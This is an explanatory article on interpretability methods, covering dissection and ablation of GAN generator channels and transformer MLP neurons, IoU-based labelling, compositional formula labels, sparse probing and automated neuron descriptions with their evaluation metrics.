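# Dissecting and ablating the internal units of GANs and transformers, and what this leaves unexplained

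## GAN generators, transformers and their internal units

Network dissection and ablation are two ways of explaining what an artificial neural network produces by examining its internal parts. A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic steps whose constants, called weights, come from training on examples. Its intermediate results are numbers that anyone with a copy of the network can record, and the components that hold them are called units. In dissection, researchers label a unit with the human concept, such as "tree" or "door", that best matches where the unit is active. In ablation, they replace the unit's value with another, run the rest of the network as usual and compare the new output with the original.

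Most early work of this kind studied networks that classify images. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) extended it in *GAN Dissection* to generative adversarial networks (GANs), which make images, and other researchers have asked similar questions about transformers, the networks behind today's language models. Because these networks are built differently, a unit is a different thing in each, and a label such as "tree unit" also means something different.

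### How a GAN makes an image

A GAN consists of two networks that engineers train against each other. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the design and compared one network to a team of counterfeiters and the other to the police. The generator, G, takes a list of random numbers z, the latent vector, and returns an image G(z). The discriminator, D, takes an image and returns the probability that it came from the training set and not from the generator. The training objective is

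min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where x is a real image and E stands for an average. Training alternates between changing the discriminator's weights to raise this quantity and changing the generator's weights to lower it; Goodfellow and colleagues used one update of each per round. Since both networks are differentiable, calculus gives, for every weight in the generator, the direction of change that would make D rate the generated images as more likely to be real.

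With unlimited capacity, the game has a single solution, in which generated images have the same distribution as training images and D returns ½ for every image. In practice, training can fail in several ways. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (De Mitri, Wang and Huber, 2025) lists common failures that include not converging and "mode collapse", in which the generator returns the same output for many different inputs.

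The training objective doesn't refer to trees, doors or any other object, and the training images have no labels. If a trained generator has a unit that matches trees, the unit arose because it helped the generated images pass as real. The network need not have such a unit.

Many of the dissection studies use a design from *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (Karras, Aila and colleagues, 2017). The design is called Progressive GAN because of how it is trained. The generator and discriminator both start with images of 4×4 pixels, and the engineers add layers for higher resolutions one block at a time. They fade each block in over 800,000 real images, then train the enlarged network on another 800,000. After training, they discard the discriminator. The finished generator runs all its layers in order each time it makes an image, as follows.

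The input is a latent vector of 512 random numbers, scaled to a fixed length so it lies on a 512-dimensional sphere. The first layer turns it into a 4×4 grid with 512 numbers at each position. Each of the 512 numbers belongs to a different channel, and a channel's values across the grid form its feature map. A convolutional layer then computes each new channel's value at a position by multiplying the values of all the old channels in the surrounding 3×3 patch by weights and adding up the results. A nonlinearity leaves positive sums unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.2. The weights are the same at every position, so the layer computes a given channel the same way everywhere on the grid.

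After two layers at one resolution, the generator doubles the grid's height and width by copying values, and two more convolutional layers refine the result. The largest version repeats these steps up to 1024×1024. The number of channels stays at 512 up to a resolution of 32×32 and then halves with each doubling, down to 16. A last layer mixes those 16 channels into red, green and blue at each pixel. The whole generator has 23.1 million weights.

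After each convolutional layer, the generator rescales the vector of channel values at each position to a fixed length. Raising one channel before this rescaling therefore slightly lowers all the others at that position, and the rescaling at the next layer couples its channels in the same way.

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) uses smaller versions of the generators, which produce 256×256 images through 15 convolutional layers. The fourth layer has 512 channels on an 8×8 grid, or 32,768 numbers per image.

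### Two meanings of "latent unit"

Writers on GANs sometimes use "latent unit" to mean a coordinate of the latent vector and sometimes to mean a hidden channel of the generator. Bau and colleagues use notation in which the two are distinct. They split the generator at some layer and write r = h(z) for the part up to that layer and x = f(r) for the rest, so the image is x = f(h(z)). A coordinate is then one entry of z, and a hidden channel is one slice of r.

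In Progressive GAN, the first layer has a separate weight from every input coordinate to every channel at each of the 16 positions, about 4.2 million weights in all. An input coordinate therefore doesn't correspond to a particular location in the image, and changing it affects every later layer. A hidden channel's feature map, however, is a coarse grid over the image, so a researcher can compare it with the locations of trees, or change the channel's values in one corner and leave the rest of the grid alone.

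Nothing in this set-up favours one input coordinate per concept. Rotating random points on a sphere doesn't change their distribution, and the first layer could cancel the rotation with a matching change to its weights. There is more reason to expect a hidden channel to match a concept, because the nonlinearity acts on each channel separately, so a rotation would change what the layer computes.

StyleGAN, a later family of generators, adds a third candidate, the intermediate vector w. De Mitri and colleagues explain that an eight-layer network converts z into w, from which the generator derives a scale and a shift for each channel. Both z and w are latent vectors in the usual sense. Methods that edit images by changing z or w work on the generator's inputs, while dissection and ablation deal with its hidden channels.

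### How a transformer writes text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which was built for translation and had one stack of layers for the source sentence and another for the output. Most language models since then have used a single stack, which predicts the next token from the ones before it.

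The model first converts each token into a vector and supplies information about its position in the text. From then on every position has its own running sum, the residual stream. Each layer contains an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, and each block adds its output to the sum. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the stream after layer i is

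r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where a(i) is the attention output and m(i) the MLP output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and every block "reads" from it by multiplying it by a matrix and "writes" to it by adding a vector.

Attention blocks move information between positions. Each block has several heads that work in parallel (eight in the original transformer). For every token a head computes three vectors, a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at all permitted positions, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted sum of the values:

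Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

where d is the length of the key vectors and softmax is the function that turns scores into such weights. A mask removes all later positions, so the model cannot look ahead at the token it has to predict.

MLP blocks work on each position separately. The original version computes

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

and the intermediate values, after the maximum and before the multiplication by W₂, are the MLP neurons. Here x has 512 entries and there are 2,048 neurons. Each neuron has one set of input weights, which determine when it is active, and one set of output weights, which determine what it adds to the stream when it is. Newer models such as Llama 3 use a more elaborate nonlinearity, but a neuron is still one number per token position.

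It matters where one measures the neuron, for the same reason that hidden channels differ from latent coordinates. The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which gives neurons what Arora and colleagues, following Elhage and colleagues, call a privileged basis. The residual stream has no such basis, because one could rotate it and adjust the surrounding matrices without changing the model's behaviour. Its individual entries are therefore poor candidates for labels. A privileged basis encourages features to align with neurons but does not guarantee it, and superposition, the packing of more features into a layer than it has dimensions, works against this alignment.

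After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Generating a paragraph takes hundreds of these predictions, each with its own activations.

### Observing a unit and intervening on it

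Suppose a researcher runs a generator on thousands of latent vectors and finds trees wherever a certain unit is high. This observation concerns P(tree | unit high), the probability of a tree given that the unit is high. It doesn't show whether the unit helps make trees. Every unit in the layer is a function of the same latent vector, so the inputs that make this unit high also fix the values of the other 511, and one of those may be producing the trees. For example, in a generator of church scenes, a unit that contributes to walls will tend to be active in pictures with doors, because doors are set in walls.

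An intervention can show whether a unit causes trees to appear or is only correlated with them. The researcher holds the other units in the layer at their original values, forces this one to a chosen value, and lets the later layers run as usual. This is written do(unit = value), and the quantity of interest becomes P(tree | do(unit = value)). Bau and colleagues intervene on sets of units, because most objects turned out to depend on more than one. If trees disappear when they force a set off and appear when they force it on, they count the set as a cause of trees.

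Ablations differ in the value they assign to a unit. Zero ablation sets it to 0, written do(unit = 0). Mean ablation sets it to its average over some dataset. Resample ablation sets it to the value it takes on a different input. For example, when a model is about to continue "The parents", a researcher might give a neuron the value it has on "The parent" and check whether the prediction changes from "are" to "is". Insertion instead forces the unit to a high value. The unit may hardly ever be zero in normal operation, which is one reason the choice of ablation can change the result.

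The effects of an ablation are harder to isolate in generated text than in images. If ablating a unit changes one token, the model predicts every later token from a different text, and the outputs with and without the ablation diverge for reasons that need not involve the unit directly. Researchers can avoid this by comparing next-token probabilities on a fixed text, but this measures only one step of generation at a time.

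### Which comes first, the unit or the object

Dissection was first applied to classifiers, whose units can aptly be called "detectors". Bau and colleagues found a unit in a scene classifier, number 150 in the last convolutional layer, that is active on aeroplanes. The classifier computes the unit's activation from the photograph and produces the scene label afterwards. A match between the unit's activation and aeroplanes is therefore already evidence that something in the picture causes the unit to activate, but it does not show which feature of aeroplanes is responsible or whether the unit affects the label.

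In a generator, unlike a classifier, the units activate before the image exists. Unit 381 in a generator of kitchen scenes is active where lamp shades will appear, but the same paper notes that it "is not detecting objects in the image", because there is no image yet. Scoring the match requires running a separate network over the finished image to mark the lamp shades. The lamp shade cannot have caused the activation. Either the unit helps to make the lamp shade or both follow from the latent vector by separate routes, and the score is the same in both cases. A match alone is therefore weaker evidence about causes in a generator than in a classifier.

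A neuron in a language model responds to the text so far, like a unit in a classifier, and contributes to the next token, like a unit in a generator. That token then becomes part of the text the neuron responds to. A label such as "Barack Obama neuron" could mean that the neuron is active after the token "Barack" or that it makes "Obama" more likely, and the first can be true without the second. Elhage and colleagues note that a model can predict the second token of a common pair like this one directly from the first token's initial vector, without using any attention head or neuron. A neuron active on "Barack" would then be active when the model predicts "Obama", even if its own output weights did not make that name more likely.

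The two roles can oppose each other. Some neurons have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions, and Elhage and colleagues suggest that these neurons may clear information out of the residual stream. If so, a label based on the text that activates such a neuron would describe the information it removes.

### What a complete record leaves open

Everything in these networks can be inspected. Anyone with the weights and the input, which is a latent vector for a GAN or the text so far for a transformer, can repeat the computation and get the same image or the same probabilities. In one sense this is a full causal account of the output, but it doesn't help explain why there is a tree on the left of the picture, because it gives millions of multiplications equal importance. Elhage and colleagues compare the task of finding a useful explanation to turning a program's binary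 code into readable source code.

The record does not show directly which of the layer's 512 channels the tree depends on, whether the tree would vanish without them, or whether the same channels make trees in other pictures. Bau and colleagues call the values at one layer r. The rest of the generator makes the whole image from r, so r must contain the information about the tree, and finding it there proves little. Bau and colleagues ask whether r splits into a small set of units on which the tree mainly depends and a remainder that has little effect on it. Such a split need not exist. If it exists for trees, it explains only the trees, and the shape of the church behind them may depend on other units, or on no small set of units. A proposed explanation therefore has to be judged both on how good the evidence is that these units cause this part of the output and on how much of the output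 they account for.

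## Matching image units with visual concepts

Network dissection labels a unit by comparing where the unit is active in an image with where a concept such as "tree" appears. Bau, Zhou and colleagues developed the method for image classifiers in *Network Dissection* (2017), running the classifiers on photographs in which people had outlined objects, parts and materials. A generator makes new images that nobody has outlined, so in their 2018 study of GANs, Bau and colleagues used a segmenter, a separate network that assigns every pixel to a class.

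### From a feature map to a label

The researcher first generates an image, say of a church, and records one unit's feature map, which might be an 8×8 grid. Enlarging the grid to the size of the image, by interpolating between its values, gives a value for every pixel. The researcher then chooses a threshold and counts a pixel as active if its value is above it. Next, the segmenter marks the pixels that show trees, and does the same for every other concept on its list. After repeating this for many images (1,000 for the scores in the 2018 study), the researcher computes the intersection over union (IoU) of unit u with each concept c:

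IoU(u, c) = |A ∩ C| / |A ∪ C|

Here A is the set of pixels where the unit is active, and C is the set of pixels that show the concept, both pooled over all the images. The concept with the highest IoU becomes the unit's label if that score is above a cut-off.

Suppose a unit is active on 30 pixels, trees cover 40, and 20 pixels belong to both sets. The union has 30 + 40 − 20 = 50 pixels, so the IoU is 20/50 = 0.4. If the researcher raises the threshold until only 10 pixels are active, all of them on trees, the intersection is 10, the union is 40, and the IoU falls to 10/40 = 0.25. Active pixels now indicate trees more reliably, but the IoU is lower because they miss three-quarters of the tree area.

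### Two rules for the threshold

Because the threshold can change the score this much, it matters who or what sets it. The two GAN studies used different rules.

In 2018, Bau and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each pair of unit and concept, picking the one that maximises the information quality ratio, I(A; C)/H(A, C). Here A is whether the unit is active at a pixel, and C is whether that pixel shows the concept, such as a tree. The numerator is the mutual information, or how much one learns about C from knowing A. The denominator is the total uncertainty about both. The ratio is 0 if A and C are independent and 1 if each determines the other. Bau and colleagues set the thresholds on a separate sample to avoid tuning them to the images used for scoring.

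This rule doesn't always pick the threshold with the highest IoU. If the invented image above has 100 pixels, the ratio is about 0.05 for the looser threshold and 0.11 for the stricter one. The rule would therefore pick the stricter threshold, giving a reported IoU of 0.25.

In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues set one threshold per unit, so that the unit is active on the top 1% of pixels over all images. The 2017 study used the top 0.5%. This method is simpler and doesn't depend on the concept, but it limits the scores a unit can reach. If trees cover 10% of all pixels, a unit active on 1% of them can have an IoU of at most 0.1, even if every active pixel is on a tree. With the 2020 cut-off of 0.04, no unit could be labelled with a concept that covers more than a quarter of all pixels. The rule favours small things over large ones, and scores from the two studies are not directly comparable.

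### What dissection found in Progressive GANs

Bau and colleagues dissected all 14 internal layers of a Progressive GAN that generates living rooms. In the first layer, almost no units matched objects, though two tended to match the ceiling. Layers 4 to 7 had many units that matched objects and their parts. From layer 10 on, the units mostly matched materials, edges and colours. In the scene classifier of the 2020 study, by contrast, the last convolutional layer had units matching more object classes than any other layer. In both networks, the object units are several layers away from the pixels, which are the classifier's input and the generator's output.

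One of the clearest matches is unit 65 in the third layer of a dining-room generator, which has an IoU of 0.34 with tables. The tables it matches vary in colour, material, shape, viewpoint and clutter, so the unit does not simply follow one pattern of pixels. Of the 512 units in the same layer, 31 match tables or parts of tables, and the fourth layer of a living-room generator has 65 units that match sofas.

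In a kitchen generator, Bau and colleagues found the widest range of objects and parts in layer 5, where they counted 19 object units, 41 part units, one material unit and six colour units. The method may partly explain the large number of parts, since the segmenter's list had 1,452 parts and only 335 objects, and the top-1% rule favours small regions. But the classifier, which they dissected with the same list and rule, had more object classes than parts in its last convolutional layer, so the method alone doesn't explain why parts were so prominent in the generator.

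The counts also changed with the training method. Bau and colleagues compared three versions of Progressive GAN. In the second version, the discriminator also received statistics on how much the images in a batch varied, which helps it detect a generator that keeps producing similar images. The number of different objects, parts and materials with a matching unit rose by more than 40%. The third version also rescaled the channel values at each position, and the number of units that matched any concept rose by a further 19%. The images became more realistic at each step. Over a single training run on bedrooms, the number of matching units and their average IoU both grew. Better generators had more labeled units in these comparisons, but three versions of one design are too few to show that this holds in general.

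These counts would mean little if random mixtures of channels matched concepts as well as single channels do. In the 2017 study, Bau and colleagues tested this by randomly rotating a classifier's layer of 256 units, so that each new "unit" was a weighted mixture of all the old ones, and dissecting the result. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%, although the rotated layer holds the same information and the next layer could undo the rotation. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses. In that classifier, at least, single units were much better candidates for labels than arbitrary directions, as one would expect if the nonlinearity tends to align concepts with channels.

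### How people named the same units

To compare the automatic labels with human ones, Bau and colleagues asked online workers to describe the 512 units in layer 4 of a living-room generator. For each unit, workers saw the images on which it was most active, with the active regions highlighted, and described those regions in one or two words. Each unit received five to nine descriptions. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word, such as "sofa", "fireplace" or "wicker". Workers did not reach this level of agreement on the other 311 units, about 61% of the layer.

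Dissection gave 154 of the 201 units a label with an IoU above 0.05, and 104 of these labels matched the word the workers had used. Most of the other 50 were near misses, such as "ottoman" for "sofa" or "curtain" for "window". When a second group of workers rated the automatic labels, most raters accepted 149 of the 154.

The five rejected labels arose because people and the program used different sets of images. In one case, people saw the 20 images with the highest activations, which mostly showed sofas, and labelled the unit "sofa". The program scored 1,000 images and labelled it "ceiling" because the unit was active on ceilings more often. Each label describes the unit's activity on the images used to choose it. The raters also judged labels by the top images, so their approval is weak evidence that a label describes the rest of a unit's activity.

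For the remaining 47 units, people agreed on a name but dissection found no confident label. Unit 11, a typical case, is active on the white stripes at the top and bottom of letterboxed pictures, a pattern the generator presumably learned from its training images. A person can see at once what the unit matches, but the segmenter's list has no entry for such stripes, so no label could score well.

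### When a label misses part of the concept

A unit can match a concept well and still be inactive in many of the images that contain it. In the kitchen generator, Bau and colleagues used unit 314, which matches parts of windows, as a window detector. They predicted that an image contained a large window, one filling more than 5% of the picture, if the unit's highest activation anywhere in the image was above 8.03. The prediction was right 78.2% of the time. Guessing would be right half the time on a sample with equal numbers of images with and without large windows.

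Nevertheless, the generator often produced large windows while unit 314 was inactive. Bau and colleagues took this to suggest that other units can also make windows. If so, the label "window unit" describes fairly well when unit 314 is active but explains little about where the generator's windows come from. To find out whether the unit helps to make windows when it is active, a researcher has to estimate its average causal effect by forcing it on and off.

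### Why low scores are hard to interpret

Most labels are based on little overlap. If a unit's active region and a concept have the same area, an IoU of 0.04 means that they share less than 8% of it. Bau and colleagues adopted this cut-off in 2017 to compare networks, and found that other cut-offs changed the number of units with labels but not the ranking of the networks. This supports using the cut-off for comparisons, but doesn't show that any particular label just above it is a good description.

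A label can be good even when the IoU is low. The classifier's aeroplane unit, number 150, has an IoU of only 0.09 with aeroplanes, but when Bau and colleagues used its peak activation to tell aeroplanes from other objects in a separate collection of photographs, the balanced accuracy was 85.6%. A unit that is strongly active on one part of an aeroplane, such as the tail, could detect aeroplanes reliably and still overlap with little of their area.

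The list of concepts is a second limit, because dissection returns the best match on the list even if a better description exists outside it. In the 2017 study, dissection labeled one classifier unit "crosswalk", while a person had described it as "horizontal lines". A wrong label that happens to overlap with a unit's active regions is harder to notice than a missing label, as with the letterbox unit.

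The segmenter also makes mistakes. The one that Bau and colleagues used in 2020 reached a mean IoU of 54.2% for materials, but only 28.8% for parts and 23.4% for whole objects. It may do better than these averages on common things like walls and beds, but a unit that matched an object's true outline exactly could still score badly against its masks. The errors are worse for unrealistic images, because the segmenter was trained on real photographs. In an older GAN that generated distorted bedrooms, Bau and colleagues found units with labels such as "sky", "ground" and "building".

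To remove these labels, they collected the images on which each unit was most active and measured how far their statistics were from those of real photographs, using a standard measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance. Leaving out the units with poor scores removed many of the spurious labels. However, this also excludes the units most associated with bad images, which anyone who wants to know why a generator fails would need to study.

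### Logical formulas as labels

Even with a perfect segmenter, a single word may also be too simple to describe a unit. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) replaced the word with a logical formula such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They scored formulas by IoU, as with single concepts, for the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier. There are too many formulas to try them all, so they used beam search. They started with the ten best single concepts, combined each with every other concept, kept the ten best results and repeated the process.

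For example, the best single label for unit 106 is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-term formula that includes bullrings, pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and other places, but excludes football fields, raises the IoU to 0.17. The unit responds to sports fields in general, and "bullring" was just the label that overlapped best. Across all units, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten.

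Mu and Andreas then read the formulas for 128 randomly chosen units. They judged that 69% of the units combined concepts meaningfully and that 31% were polysemantic, meaning active on at least some unrelated things. Telling the two apart took human judgement, because a formula can look incoherent when the unit isn't. For example, one unit's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". All three have vertical rails, which were missing from the list of concepts.

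The higher scores should be interpreted with some caution. A complete search that allows longer formulas also includes the shorter ones, so its best score can never go down, and each added "OR" may cover a few more active pixels. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) point out in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* that with no limit on length, the attainable IoU would approach 1 and the formula would be useless to a reader. They also checked how often beam search misses the best formula of up to three concepts. Their algorithm computes an upper limit on the IoU that any extension of a formula could reach, and discards the formula if this limit is below a score it can already guarantee.

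Beam search had missed the best formula for 9% to 39% of units, depending on the classifier. The improvements in IoU were tiny, for example from 0.073 to 0.077 on average in one network, but the formulas sometimes differed in what they implied about a unit. For one unit, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms. The images contained no ball pits in dining rooms, so they could not support this. The exact search found a formula with the same score that applied the exception only to flowers.

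All these labels describe a unit at its most active. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divided each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges and searched for a formula for each range. Unit 368 of their classifier matched windmills in one range, closets in another and amusement parks in a third. The share of units counted as polysemantic rose to about 85% when they included every unit whose labels were unrelated across the ranges, although they stress that this count is subjective.

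The same study shows that a high IoU can be misleading. Average IoU was highest, at 0.27, for the lowest range of activations, and only 0.09 for the highest range. But the labels in the lowest range were mostly strings of colours and common backgrounds, such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey", and the same kind of label appeared throughout untrained networks. These formulas score well because they cover much of every image. La Rosa and colleagues therefore recommend reporting several measures together. One is the share of a unit's active area that falls within the label, which is 20/30 in the tree example with the looser threshold. For three-concept formulas on the top 0.5% of activations, this share averaged only 15%.

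The fixed list of concepts is an easier limitation to remove. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) lets the user type in any concepts, which a segmenter then finds in the images. For the highest range of activations in a scene classifier, the mean IoU was 0.079 with the segmenter's outlines and 0.070 with outlines drawn by people. A user who suspected a letterbox unit could add "white stripe" to the list, but the label would depend on whether the segmenter can find white stripes, and someone would still have to think of the right words.

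These refinements were tested on classifiers. The formulas need only feature maps and masks, so nothing obvious prevents their use on a GAN, but the percentages above may not hold there. The need for masks also limits the approach to units with a spatial map, so *CoSy* (2024) describes it as suited mainly to convolutional networks.

Some newer methods don't use masks. *LINE* (2026) uses a language model and a text-to-image model to propose and refine a label over several rounds, though for a polysemantic unit it may pursue only one of the unit's meanings. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) includes a test in which a separate image generator draws pictures of the proposed label and the researchers check whether the unit's average activity on them is high. Some units are strongly active on almost everything, so the researchers also measure how well the unit's activity separates these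 pictures from random ones. Deliberately changing the input in this way gives stronger evidence than finding a match in images that happen to be available. However, the test works only for networks that take images as input, so it can't be used on a GAN generator.

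## Describing language-model neurons from the text that activates them

Network dissection needs a mask that marks where a concept appears, and text has no ready equivalent. Researchers could label each token as a segmenter labels each pixel, which works well for simple properties such as capital letters. But many concepts don't belong to any one token. French, for example, is a property of a whole passage, and a neuron that responds to it might be active on every token, only on the nouns, or only at the end of a phrase. Attention heads also make the activation at one token depend on earlier tokens, so a neuron that is active on "bank" may be responding to the word "river" ten words earlier.

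In place of the mask, researchers have read the excerpts that most activate a neuron, trained small classifiers to find neurons that predict a chosen concept, or had another language model describe the neuron and then tested the description.

### Reading the strongest examples

A researcher can label a neuron by running the model over a large collection of text, recording the neuron's activation at every token, and reading the 10 or 20 excerpts with the highest activations. If they all concern baseball, the researcher labels the neuron "baseball".

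Describing a neuron from the text that activates it most strongly can mislead, as Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) described in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT is an early transformer that computes vectors for text but doesn't write any. The strongest examples for one neuron often shared an obvious theme when they came from a single collection of text, but the same neuron seemed to have a different theme when the examples came from another collection. The researchers attributed this partly to the geometry of BERT's vectors and partly to each collection covering only a narrow slice of possible English sentences.

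Suppose a neuron is active on both song titles and match reports. It will look like a song neuron in a collection of music reviews and a sports neuron in a sports archive, because each collection lacks the examples that would correct the mistake. Bolukbasi and colleagues found the same problem for linear combinations of neurons, so a clear theme among the top examples doesn't show that a neuron is a better unit of explanation than an arbitrary combination. They recommended testing any proposed meaning on several collections.

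### Starting from the concept

Sparse probing instead starts with a concept chosen by the researcher and looks for the neurons that predict it. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) did this for over 100 features of text, including a passage's language, a word's part of speech and a named person's occupation. It covered seven open Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights.

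For each feature, the researcher labels examples with z = 1 if the feature is present and z = 0 if it isn't, records the activations a of one layer's MLP neurons, and trains a classifier called a probe:

P(z = 1) = σ(w·a + b), with at most k non-zero entries in w

Here σ converts any number into a probability. An ordinary probe may use every neuron in the layer, while a probe with k = 1 uses only the neuron that best predicts the feature. Choosing the neurons is the hard part because a layer of 14,336 neurons, the size used in Llama-3.1-8B, has more than 100 million possible pairs. For small k, Gurnee and colleagues first discarded unpromising neurons, then used an algorithm that can prove it has found the best subset of the rest. For larger k, they started with many neurons and repeatedly dropped those with the smallest weights.

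"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" reports that single neurons in the middle layers of language models seemed to be dedicated to features of the context, such as whether the text is Python code. In the early layers, compound words such as "social security" were represented by several neurons, each of which also activated on many unrelated phrases. Larger models used fewer neurons per feature on average, though many features didn't follow this trend.

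The neuron a probe finds depends heavily on the examples without the feature. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians. If all the examples are names of people, some of them politicians, the probe may find a neuron that responds to anything political, including "The Democratic Party". If the other examples are random words, it may find a neuron that responds to any person, because few random words refer to people. For features that span many tokens, such as a passage being in French, the researcher can average a neuron's activation over the whole passage, but the average doesn't distinguish a neuron for French nouns from one for French verbs.

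The probe's errors can hint at such mismatches. A neuron that is active only in French text but inactive in half of it may respond to something narrower, such as French nouns. If it is active in all French text and in much other text, it may respond to something broader or to several unrelated things. Even a probe without errors would show only that the neuron's activation carries information about the feature, not that later layers use that information.

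### Descriptions written by another model

A probe can only find concepts that someone has thought to label. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) introduced a method that starts from the neuron instead and still produces a numerical score. OpenAI applied it to all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019.

They first gave GPT-4 some excerpts on which a neuron was strongly active, with the activation at each token, and asked for a short description. Next, GPT-4 received only the description and some text, and predicted the neuron's activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. A model in this role is called a simulator. The score is the correlation between the real activations a and the simulated ones s:

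ρ = average of (a − ā)(s − s̄) / (σₐσₛ)

where ā and s̄ are the means and σₐ and σₛ the standard deviations. Perfect predictions score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.

The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons had a description that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI called most of these neurons "not very interesting". According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, descriptions captured more than half of the variance for 5,203 neurons, or 1.7% of the total. The share of variance captured is the square of the correlation, so these descriptions had correlations above about 0.7.

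The scores may have been low because the neurons have no short description, or because GPT-4 is bad at finding one or at predicting activations from it. OpenAI found some evidence for the second explanation. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4, more capable models scored higher, and scores rose when GPT-4 revised its descriptions after looking for counterexamples.

Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce, a research organisation, improved each step in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024) and described all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A neuron's activations in this model can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, so they described each extreme separately. One neuron, for example, has strongly negative activations on places on the American west coast and strongly positive activations on words such as "Eastern".

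For each extreme, a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o-mini wrote 25 candidate descriptions from 10 to 20 excerpts. Choi and colleagues trained a small simulator to score every candidate on 20 other excerpts with extreme activations and five random ones, and kept the highest-scoring candidate. Scoring matters because the candidates vary widely in quality. For one neuron in the last layer, a sample of five candidates included "mentions of stability, reliability", which scored 0.08, and "word fragments 'ab'", with examples such as "stab" and "CAB", which scored 0.86. The whole project cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron.

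Choi and colleagues compared these descriptions with human ones by having four experts try the task. The highest-scoring expert, also one of the paper's authors, then described 100 random neurons. On fresh excerpts, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the human ones 0.55. The simulator had learned from descriptions in the automated style, which might have raised their scores, so Choi and colleagues repeated the comparison with a general-purpose model as the simulator. Both averages fell, but the automated descriptions still scored higher, at 0.38 to 0.34.

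The comparison shows that automated descriptions can match a careful person's on this measure, though the program chose from 25 attempts per neuron and the person from about three. The absolute scores are harder to interpret because they partly reflect the simulator. The same descriptions scored 0.61 with one simulator and 0.38 with another. Choi and colleagues warn that a trained simulator may learn associations between descriptions and activations that no human reader would make.

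### Choosing a measure that catches bad descriptions

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's descriptions more strictly in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They treated each description as a claim that the neuron is active on all text that fits the description and on no other text. Even the highest-scoring descriptions had high error rates.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) traced the discrepancy to the choice of text for scoring. Its framework, NeuronEval, reduces almost every existing method to a comparison of two lists, one of the neuron's activation on each input and one of whether the described concept is present in that input. The methods differ in where the inputs and labels come from and in the formula that turns the two lists into a score.

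A small example shows why the formula matters. A neuron responds to pets, and the test set has six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the first three. Oikarinen and colleagues define recall as the share of active inputs that contain the concept, and precision as the share of inputs containing the concept on which the neuron is active. (Gurnee and colleagues use the two names the other way round, because their probe predicts the concept from the neuron.) Four possible descriptions then score as follows:

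| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose a neuron is active on every image of a pet and on no others. The descriptions "pet" and "animal" then have the same recall, since every active image shows an animal, and "pet" and "dog" have the same precision, since the neuron is active on every dog. IoU, the measure used in network dissection, is higher for "pet" than for either of the others.

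The raters of the GAN labels looked at a neuron's strongest examples and judged whether a label fit them. This method effectively measures recall, so it can't expose a label that is too broad.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two tests and applied them to 18 measures. The missing-labels test randomly deletes half of the correct concept's labels, as if the description were too narrow. The extra-labels test randomly adds labels until there are about twice as many, as if the description were too broad. The score should fall in both tests. A measure passes if its score falls by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons, both for real neurons in vision and language models and for simulated ones that match a concept perfectly.

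The five measures that passed both tests were IoU, F1, correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC. F1 combines precision and recall, and always ranks descriptions in the same order as IoU because F1 = 2·IoU/(1 + IoU). Cosine similarity is like correlation but doesn't subtract the means, so it is sensitive to a neuron's average activation. AUPRC summarises precision and recall over all possible thresholds. Recall alone failed the extra-labels test because it never fell, and precision alone failed the missing-labels test because it fell for only 46% of real neurons. Two other measures gave borderline results.

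Most failures involved rare concepts. Suppose a concept appears in one input out of 1,000, and a neuron is active on exactly those inputs. If a description covers those inputs and an equal number of others, IoU falls from 1 to 0.5. Accuracy, the share of inputs on which the neuron and the description agree, falls only from 100% to 99.9%, because nearly all inputs have neither the concept nor an active neuron.

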